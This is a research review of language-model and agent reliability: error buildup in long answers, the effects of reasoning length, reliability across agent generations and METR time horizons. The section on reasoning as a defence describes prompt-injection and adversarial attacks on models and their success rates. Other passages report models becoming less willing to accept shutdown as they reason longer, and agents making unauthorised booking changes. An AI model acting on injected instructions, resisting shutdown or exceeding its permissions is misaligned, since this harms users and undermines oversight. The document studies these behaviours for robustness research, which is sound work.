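In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied how errors build up within individual long factual answers and concluded that bigger language models are less reliable. Comparing separate runs can't show this buildup.

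The study covers 11 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, all answering without written reasoning. The prompts came from FActScore (biographies), LongFact++ (general topics) and WildHallucinations (people and things mentioned in real chatbot conversations). A Claude model split each answer into separate claims and looked for support for each one, either on the web or in a fixed set of web pages. Claims without support counted as false. Chakrabarti then estimated how the chance of a false claim changes from the start of an answer to the end.

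In the Qwen3 family, the error rate at the start of a biography fell with model size, from 97% to 14%. The relative rise in the error rate from start to end was much larger for the 32B model (229.6%) than for the 1.7B model (5.8%). The table converts the biography results into absolute rates. Its last column gives the odds of a false claim (false claims per true claim) at the end divided by the odds at the start.

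| Qwen3 model | False at start | False at end | Points added | Relative rise | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97% | 99% | 2 | 2% | 2.1 times |
| 1.7B | 90% | 95% | 5 | 6% | 2.3 times |
| 4B | 67% | 92% | 26 | 39% | 5.9 times |
| 8B | 42% | 69% | 27 | 63% | 3.1 times |
| 14B | 16% | 36% | 20 | 127% | 3.0 times |
| 32B | 14% | 45% | 32 | 230% | 5.2 times |

The largest model gets much worse as it writes, but at the end of a biography it is still right more than half the time, while the smallest is almost always wrong. Over whole answers, 91% of the smallest model's claims were false, compared with 35% of the largest model's. On LongFact++, the figures were 63% and 25%. The larger model is therefore more reliable for most users, and Chakrabarti's conclusion holds only if reliability means how well a model maintains its initial accuracy.

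The WildHallucinations results are less favourable to large models. Qwen3-32B lost most of its early advantage as its error rate rose from 45% at the start to about 85% at the end, close to the smallest model's 92%. These estimates are rough because the test used only 48 prompts.

Much of the 39-fold difference comes from a ceiling on relative increases. If 90% of a model's claims are false at the start, that share can rise by at most 11% in relative terms, even if every claim at the end is false. The odds of a false claim have no such ceiling, and by that measure the 32B model's decline was a little over twice as steep as the 1.7B model's. Larger models also don't always decline more steeply. On biographies, the odds grew most in the smallest of the three Llama models, and they grew less in the larger OLMo model than in the smaller one. On LongFact++, however, the largest model in each family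 declined more steeply than the smallest.

Part of the decline may come from the order in which people and models present facts. A biography usually opens with well-known information, such as a person's nationality and profession, and moves on to more obscure details. A large model gets the well-known facts right but makes more mistakes on the obscure ones, so its error rate rises as the biography goes on. A very small model gets both wrong, so its error rate has little room to rise. The statistical model allows for some topics being harder than others, but not for later facts being harder than earlier ones.

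Whatever the cause, the accuracy of a text's opening is a poor guide to the accuracy of the rest. A reader who checks the first few claims in a biography written by Qwen3-32B will probably find them true, but nearly half the claims at the end are false.

### Whether one false claim causes the next

Chakrabarti argues that false claims help cause later ones, much as a wrong total led to further errors in the running-sum task. To test this, he compared how often false claims followed true claims with how often they followed other false claims. He used only LongFact++ answers that contained both true and false claims, so that topics a model knew nothing about would not distort the result.

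| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises steadily with size, but the difference hardly changes from 1.7B upwards. From that size on, the ratio grows because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim. The 8B model is more accurate even straight after a false claim than the smallest model is after a true one. In a smaller test at lower temperatures, the ratio stayed above 1 for every model, so the pattern does not depend on highly random sampling.

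These figures don't prove that one false claim causes another. Obscure facts about the same period of someone's life may come one after another, and a model that lacks the first probably lacks the second.

To look for a mechanism, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, usually from the same family. For each possible next token, let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the stronger model's probability. A positive δ means that the model overrates the token by the stronger model's standards. Then:

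average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The averages are over the tokens the model might pick. The first term measures the overall gap between the two models. The second term, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is high when the model greatly overrates some tokens and not others, so that a single unlucky pick can commit it to a false statement. The formula resembles the earlier split into bias and variance, but here the variation is between possible tokens at one point in one answer. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-14B, both terms shrank, but risk's share of the total grew from 31% to 49%.

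Both risk and the model's uncertainty jump at the start of the first false claim in an answer. The uncertainty halves within one token, but the risk takes about three to five tokens to halve. This makes later false claims harder to detect. Semantic entropy, a common detector, samples several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, its warning signal was 28% to 34% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. The study contained nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones.

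Chakrabarti then tested whether reducing the risk would reduce false claims. The stronger model ran alongside the weaker one, and the software did the following:

1. It watched for places where the weaker model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's preferred token.
2. For two tokens at or just after such a place, it lowered the probability of tokens whose δ was far from the average.
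3. It adjusted the probabilities so that the average δ stayed the same, which kept the overall gap between the models fixed.

The new probability of a token x was proportional to p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)), where p(x) is the weaker model's probability and μ is the average δ. The parameter λ sets how much the variance shrinks, and ν keeps the average unchanged.

This cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by between 35% and 74% in six models. The share fell from 35% to 13% for Qwen3-8B, from 22% to 9% for Qwen3-14B and from 61% to 39% for OLMo-3-7B. The answers stayed the same length and contained about as many claims, so the models did not improve by saying less. Increasing the variance brought little or no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the benefit did not come just from disturbing the text.

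The size of the effect is less certain. Chakrabarti tried several settings and reported the best one for each model, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The Qwen3 and OLMo results rest on only about 20 answers per model. No person checked the Claude model's verdicts. Although the average gap stayed fixed, the software used the stronger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to suppress, so some of the stronger model's knowledge may have influenced the answers.

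A second version of the test changed only the tokens between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is weaker evidence because Chakrabarti chose cases in which the second claim was already false, so any change that redirected the text would have made some of those claims true. In the earlier comparison, half of Qwen3-8B's claims after a false claim were true without any intervention, while the intervention prevented only 33% to 39% of that model's second false claims.

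Chakrabarti presents the results as an upper limit on what this kind of control could achieve, not as a method ready for use. Correcting Qwen3-14B required running Qwen3-32B alongside it at every token, and anyone with enough computing power for that could ask the larger model directly. The method also could not correct the best available model, since there would be no stronger model to run alongside it.

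## How longer reasoning affects reliability

A model can also use more computing power without getting larger, by writing out more intermediate steps before it answers. In the running-sum test, this stopped earlier errors from causing later ones. But in the study of error-incoherence, errors were less consistent in longer runs on the same question. The effect of longer reasoning on reliability depends on the task, and can also depend on how researchers vary the length.

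### Setting a budget or comparing answers

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use extra computing power on a question: one longer chain of reasoning, several complete answers combined by a vote or a checker, and a search through partial answers. These methods fail in different ways, so a result for one may not hold for the others. Most studies of reasoning length concern the single longer chain.

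Researchers study the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They can control the length by choosing an effort level, requesting a number of tokens, or adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop. Or they can leave the length uncontrolled and compare the model's short answers with its long ones.

The second method makes it easy to confuse the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and 40% of hard questions right with about 5,000. Doubling the token budget raises these rates to 92% and 50%. More reasoning helped on both, but the long answers are still less accurate than the short ones because they answer harder questions.

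*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models used more tokens on questions they got wrong, yet did better overall at a higher effort setting. Models may also reason longer because they don't know the answer. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B used an average of 412 tokens on Arabic questions about facts it didn't know and 210 on questions about facts it did know.

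Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but a long reasoning run may still just be a sign that the model is confused, as with error-incoherence. Setting a reasoning budget avoids this problem, but the settings aren't equivalent across models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), models at their highest settings used from 1,076 tokens per trial (Claude Opus 4.6) to 7,611 (GPT-5.2).

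### Two fruits and other distractions

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, with both methods. To compare unprompted lengths, they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and averaged the accuracy at each rank across questions.

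In the counting task, the prompt might begin with the premise that you have an apple and an orange. One to five distracting sentences follow, such as a friend's riddle about a 61% probability that the fruits are particular varieties. The final question is how many fruits you have, and the answer is always two.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right with little or no reasoning, but 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With snippets of Python code as distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80% at larger reasoning budgets. With no budget set, DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but setting larger budgets did not cause the same drop. R1 may therefore reason longer on questions that confuse it, so Opus 4's result is better evidence that longer reasoning itself reduces accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same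 at every budget, and on the Python version it improved with more reasoning.

The models' written reasoning suggests two causes of the errors. Models tried to use every detail in the prompt, so they considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. They also mistook easy questions for famous hard ones. In one prompt, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Models recognised the "birthday paradox" and began calculating. With set reasoning budgets, o3 did better when there were more distractors, apparently because they hid the resemblance to the famous problems.

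The second task was to predict students' grades from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor; its correlation with the real grades was 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. The other models' results were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved. Including 8 or 16 examples of students and their grades in the prompt made every model more accurate and largely removed the decline.

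The third task used logic puzzles in which the model works out from a list of clues which person has which job, house and so on. When models chose their own reasoning length, longer answers to the same puzzle were less accurate. In the longest answers, models tended to try every possible arrangement and express doubt about earlier deductions, but a model that had already gone wrong would do the same. With set reasoning budgets, the trends were much less regular. As the budget grew, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered, while o3 improved on the largest puzzles.

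Reasoning length can also change a model's answers about itself. When asked how it would feel about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answer that accepted it 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot. For o3, the rate rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

These declines are not typical of easy tasks. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences added. Larger models had done worse on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, but longer reasoning mostly did not lower accuracy on them, so increasing model size and lengthening reasoning seem to cause different failures. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out a decline, so their results show that it can happen but not how often.

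### Losing a right answer

On competition mathematics, longer reasoning greatly improves accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy falls slightly, if at all. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two older 32-billion-parameter models to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens on 60 problems. The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. They report the drop as statistically significant, but it amounts to about half a problem. On 198 science questions, the same model's accuracy peaked at 10,000 tokens and then fell by 2.5 points, or about five questions. Accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

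A small overall drop in accuracy can hide many newly wrong answers, because other answers change from wrong to right. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that went from right to wrong by cutting off a model's reasoning after each step and making it answer. They call it harmful overthinking when the model is right at some step but wrong at the end. Among five models that reason about images, this happened on about 4% to more than 20% of questions, depending on the model and the test.

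These figures probably overstate what better stopping could achieve. A model that wavers between answers counts as having solved the question if it reaches the right one at any point, even by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky hits should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was rarer there (11%, compared with 24% on questions without options). This is a fair point, but the two sets of questions may differ in other ways. Stopping at the first right answer also requires knowing which answer is right. The practical early-stopping methods they tried shortened the reasoning but did not prevent these losses.

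*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports similar losses in six open models, whose final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the best they reached during reasoning. Again, researchers can identify the best stopping point only afterwards.

Stronger models may still overthink. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that outside trial users saw worse performance at higher effort levels. Its own staff saw the model repeatedly reconsider its answers and recheck ones it had already verified. These are informal impressions, and Anthropic gives no failure rate. None of these 2026 studies repeats the fruit-counting task, so it is unclear whether the newest models would still fail it.

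### Reasoning as a defence against attacks

The strongest evidence that longer reasoning improves reliability comes from tests against deliberate attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning, without training them against the attacks.

In the main experiments, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened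 in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading.

Human testers also found o1-preview harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Forty experienced testers attacked the model without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.

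Zaremba and colleagues describe several exceptions:

- Longer reasoning did little when the rules were ambiguous. Given a harmful request, the attacking model could rephrase it until a helpful answer no longer clearly broke the rules. Real safety policies contain many such grey areas, so this exception may matter more in practice than the arithmetic results.
- In some tests, attack success rose before it fell. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't work out seven times the right answer, so it couldn't do what the attacker wanted.
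- An attacker could sometimes persuade the model to reason less. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
- At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in typical runs. A higher setting helped on average, but an unusually long run at a given setting was a bad sign.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when an attacker could read the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places for forbidden content to appear.

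*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. More recent figures from Anthropic do not show that pattern. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when an attacker planted instructions in material an agent would read and no extra safeguards were in place.

| Model | Coding: with reasoning, without | Computer use: with, without | Web browsing: with, without |
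|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 17.44% | 7.14%, 6.21% | 31.5%, 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 0.29% | 2.25%, 6.04% | 0.93%, 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.41% | 0.54%, 0.39% | 3.70%, 4.30% |

Reasoning more than halved the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in web browsing. It made little difference to Opus 5, which had little room to improve. The choice of model mattered far more. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded 8 to 13 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5, although the coding attacks had been tuned on earlier models, which may make Opus 5 look more robust than it is. These tests only compared reasoning on with reasoning off, so they don't show whether attacks would fail more often as reasoning effort increases, as they did with o1.

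### Recalling facts

For factual questions, some reasoning is often better than none, but further reasoning adds little. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models three sets of questions to answer without looking anything up. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" when unsure.

Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no effect. But several models gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

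Most of these changes occurred because the models became more or less willing to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were on questions it had declined at lower effort. In one example, the model invented details as its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers, but for 93% of the questions it no longer got wrong, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

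Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument like Majumdar's: reasoning can't add information about an arbitrary fact that the model never stored. Reasoning can still help the model retrieve facts it did store. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B and found that reasoning improved recall even for simple questions.

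Part of the benefit of longer reasoning came from its length, regardless of content. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens reduced the benefit. Real reasoning did better than filler because the model generated related facts that led it to the answer. When some of those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

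*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has stored from those it hasn't. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't state directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

The limit still holds for open models from late 2026 on obscure facts. Aijaz and colleagues built a set of 791,060 questions from Arabic Wikipedia. The table shows how gpt-oss-120B did on the same 125,408 questions in Arabic at three effort levels.

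| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 370 | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| High | 1,499 | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |

Using eighteen times as many tokens raised accuracy by about six percentage points. This figure overstates the gain because the table excludes questions on which the model too often ran out of tokens before answering.

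Wrong answers became less common here but much more common for gpt-oss-20b in the earlier study. The models and questions differ, but abstention probably explains much of the contrast. At low effort, gpt-oss-120B almost never declined to answer, so longer reasoning had few refusals to turn into guesses. Jung and Gonen likewise found that reasoning models were more likely than others to answer as if invented things existed, but that gpt-oss-20b did so less often at medium effort than at low. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always produce more false answers. The risk is greatest for a model that declines many questions at low effort but guesses at them after reasoning for longer.

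## Reliability across successive generations of AI agents

Most users replace last year's model with this year's rather than choosing between sizes of the same model, and they want to know whether the new one is more dependable. Commercial developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, so studies of commercial agents compare them by release date. These studies can show whether reliability has improved, but they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training methods.

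### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the four properties they say make up reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded severity. The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026 and include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. From *τ-bench*, the customer-service test, the researchers used 26 airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They tested each agent in six ways:

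- **Repetition.** The agent did every task five times.
- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences.
- **Faults.** Software disrupted 20% of the agent's tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar failures.
- **Changed formats.** The tools returned the same information in another form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or under renamed fields.
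- **Confidence.** After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.
- **Rule-breaking.** Another language model read the record of each run and looked for violations, such as an unauthorised change to a booking, and graded their severity.

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, and the individual measures changed by different amounts.

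| Measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Performance on reworded requests | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Performance with faults or changed formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on *τ-bench*, no better or worse on GAIA |
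| Following rules | Clearly fewer violations |

On repeated runs, agents tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order, and on GAIA their computing use varied widely. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common rule violations. Most violations were of low or moderate severity.

The high scores for handling faults are less impressive than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software tries a disrupted call up to three times before passing the error to the agent, and the successive tries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent has to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls. Most of these errors are obvious failures such as timeouts. Only about one call in 500 returns truncated, malformed or empty data, which an agent could mistake for a real answer.

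### A consistency score that rewards steady failure

The finding that consistency has barely improved depends on how Rabanser and colleagues measure it. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.8², or 0.64, and one that succeeds in 10% scores (−0.8)², which is also 0.64. An agent that succeeds in 50% scores zero, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Consistent failure therefore scores as high as consistent success, and an agent that never completes a task gets the maximum score of 1.

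This is deliberate, because the score is meant to be separate from capability. But it also means an agent can become more useful and less consistent at the same time, as in this invented example with 100 tasks.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 20 | 60 |
| Tasks it solves half the time | 10 | 30 |
| Tasks it never solves | 70 | 10 |
| Average success rate | 25% | 75% |
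| Outcome consistency | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The new agent can be trusted with three times as many tasks as the old one, but its consistency score is lower. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, would show the improvement.

The same effect could explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Small models may also fail the same tasks every time. The models' relative sizes are also an inference, based on product tiers such as Google's Flash and Pro. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and the software around the model.

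Differences in randomness also complicate the comparison over time. The researchers set the temperature to zero for ordinary models, which removes most of the randomness from their output. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their developers' defaults. Most of the reasoning models in the study are recent, so the newer models' output may have been more random than the older models'. This could explain some of the lack of improvement in consistency. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

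The overall score also includes things that many users wouldn't call reliability. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself the average of three parts: getting the same outcome, taking the same actions, and using the same amount of time and money. Consistency of outcome therefore makes up only a ninth of the total, the same share as consistency in time and money. A customer who wants a refund doesn't care in which order the agent looked things up, though an auditor might.

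The predictability part, on the other hand, should rise with accuracy even if agents get no better at telling which tasks they will fail. It is one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though its confidence is the same for successes and failures. The small rise in the overall score therefore looks even weaker, since higher accuracy alone should have contributed to it.

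### How far the results reach

The study covers only two benchmarks, and one of them is small. *τ-bench* has 50 airline tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Each task is therefore worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Dropping the faulty tasks was still the right choice, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. Calibration scores improved markedly on the cleaned set.

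Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. GPT-6 Astra's steadier results inside Codex show how much the scaffold can matter. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They have not tested any models from the second half of 2026.

A more basic objection is that reliability doesn't need its own science because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. An agent that succeeds every time is perfectly consistent and can safely state 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. An operator can find the tasks that an agent always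 fails and keep it away from them, but can't do this for an agent that fails different tasks on each run.

The reply is right about today's agents, but high accuracy raises the minimum possible outcome consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency score is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. High benchmark accuracy guarantees much less about robustness, since an agent could do almost perfectly on the original wording and poorly on a paraphrase.

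How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews everything it does, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

### METR's time horizons

METR, whose data Ord used for his half-lives, reports its results as time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. It describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times shorter when the agent succeeds.

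The version of the test that METR described in March 2026 has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled people to do the work and took the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, and it relied on estimates for the rest. Each model typically tries each task eight times, and each try either passes or fails.

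METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one-half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and a sixteenth when β = 0.5. A flatter curve therefore means a wider gap between the two horizons.

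A model can succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates as it tests new models, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in which group could rely on GPT-5 for some work near its horizon.

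### The horizon for near-certain success

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, but an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes.

Many jobs need more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending a curve gives an estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the curve. The table shows three such estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. The first two rows use curves that METR fitted to its data. The third keeps the standard 50% horizon and applies Ord's constant-hazard model, in which the chance of failure per minute of human working time never changes.

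| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Logistic with the same slope for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Constant hazard | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | 10 minutes |

The estimates of the 50% horizon differ by a factor of less than 1.5, but the estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of more than 30. The constant-hazard model's 99% estimate is probably too high, since its 80% horizon is more than three times the one from METR's fit. It is harder to choose between the estimates of 19 seconds and two minutes, but the curve with a shared slope did best in METR's test on held-out tasks.

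METR also tried a curve that assumes a model fails at least one attempt in 200, however easy the task. On that assumption, no task is short enough for 99.9% reliability, so a 99.9% horizon doesn't exist.

The standard curve is so flat partly because models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few of them flatten it along its whole length, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. An agent's failures on easy tasks can therefore make it look better at long ones. METR showed this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

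### Whether the gap between 50% and 80% has widened

Both horizons have grown quickly. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) gives METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 as of GPT-5's release in August 2025. The table adds the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
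| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time, grew about fivefold. The 80% horizon grew nearly threefold. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the length of tasks agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they can usually complete.

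However, the change in the ratio may not be real. METR used a smaller set of tasks for the first three models than for Claude Opus 4.6, but this probably matters little. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set in January, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. The width of the margins is a bigger problem, since the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks and many of their lengths are estimates.

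Errors in the task lengths also tend to widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR found that one person's completion time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and an estimate within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the 50% horizon of the strongest models. Tasks that are longer than they look lower the 80% horizon. A rough correction by METR (2026) changes Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6.0. METR is very unsure of this correction, but it removes most of the apparent change in the ratio since GPT-5.

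The shared-slope curve predicted new results better than the one with a separate slope for each model, so there is little evidence that slopes really differ. If every model has the same β, every model also has the same ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon, about 5.2 on METR's fit. METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar. The safest reading is that the 80% horizon has grown a lot, but the data can't establish whether it has fallen further behind the 50% horizon.

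Even a constant ratio wouldn't mean a constant gap in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall within that 2-to-30-minute range and that of Claude Opus 4.6 lies above it, so the ratios for these models aren't comparable.

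Figures for later models are even less certain. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's work on time horizons and the study by Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in different senses. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. To finish a longer task, an agent has to make fewer unrepaired errors per hour of work, and newer agents clearly do. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that reliability has barely improved, ask whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Both findings can be true, because an agent can make far fewer unrepaired errors per hour and still get mixed results on tasks near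 its new limit.

### From checkable tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a program can usually check the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests check it.

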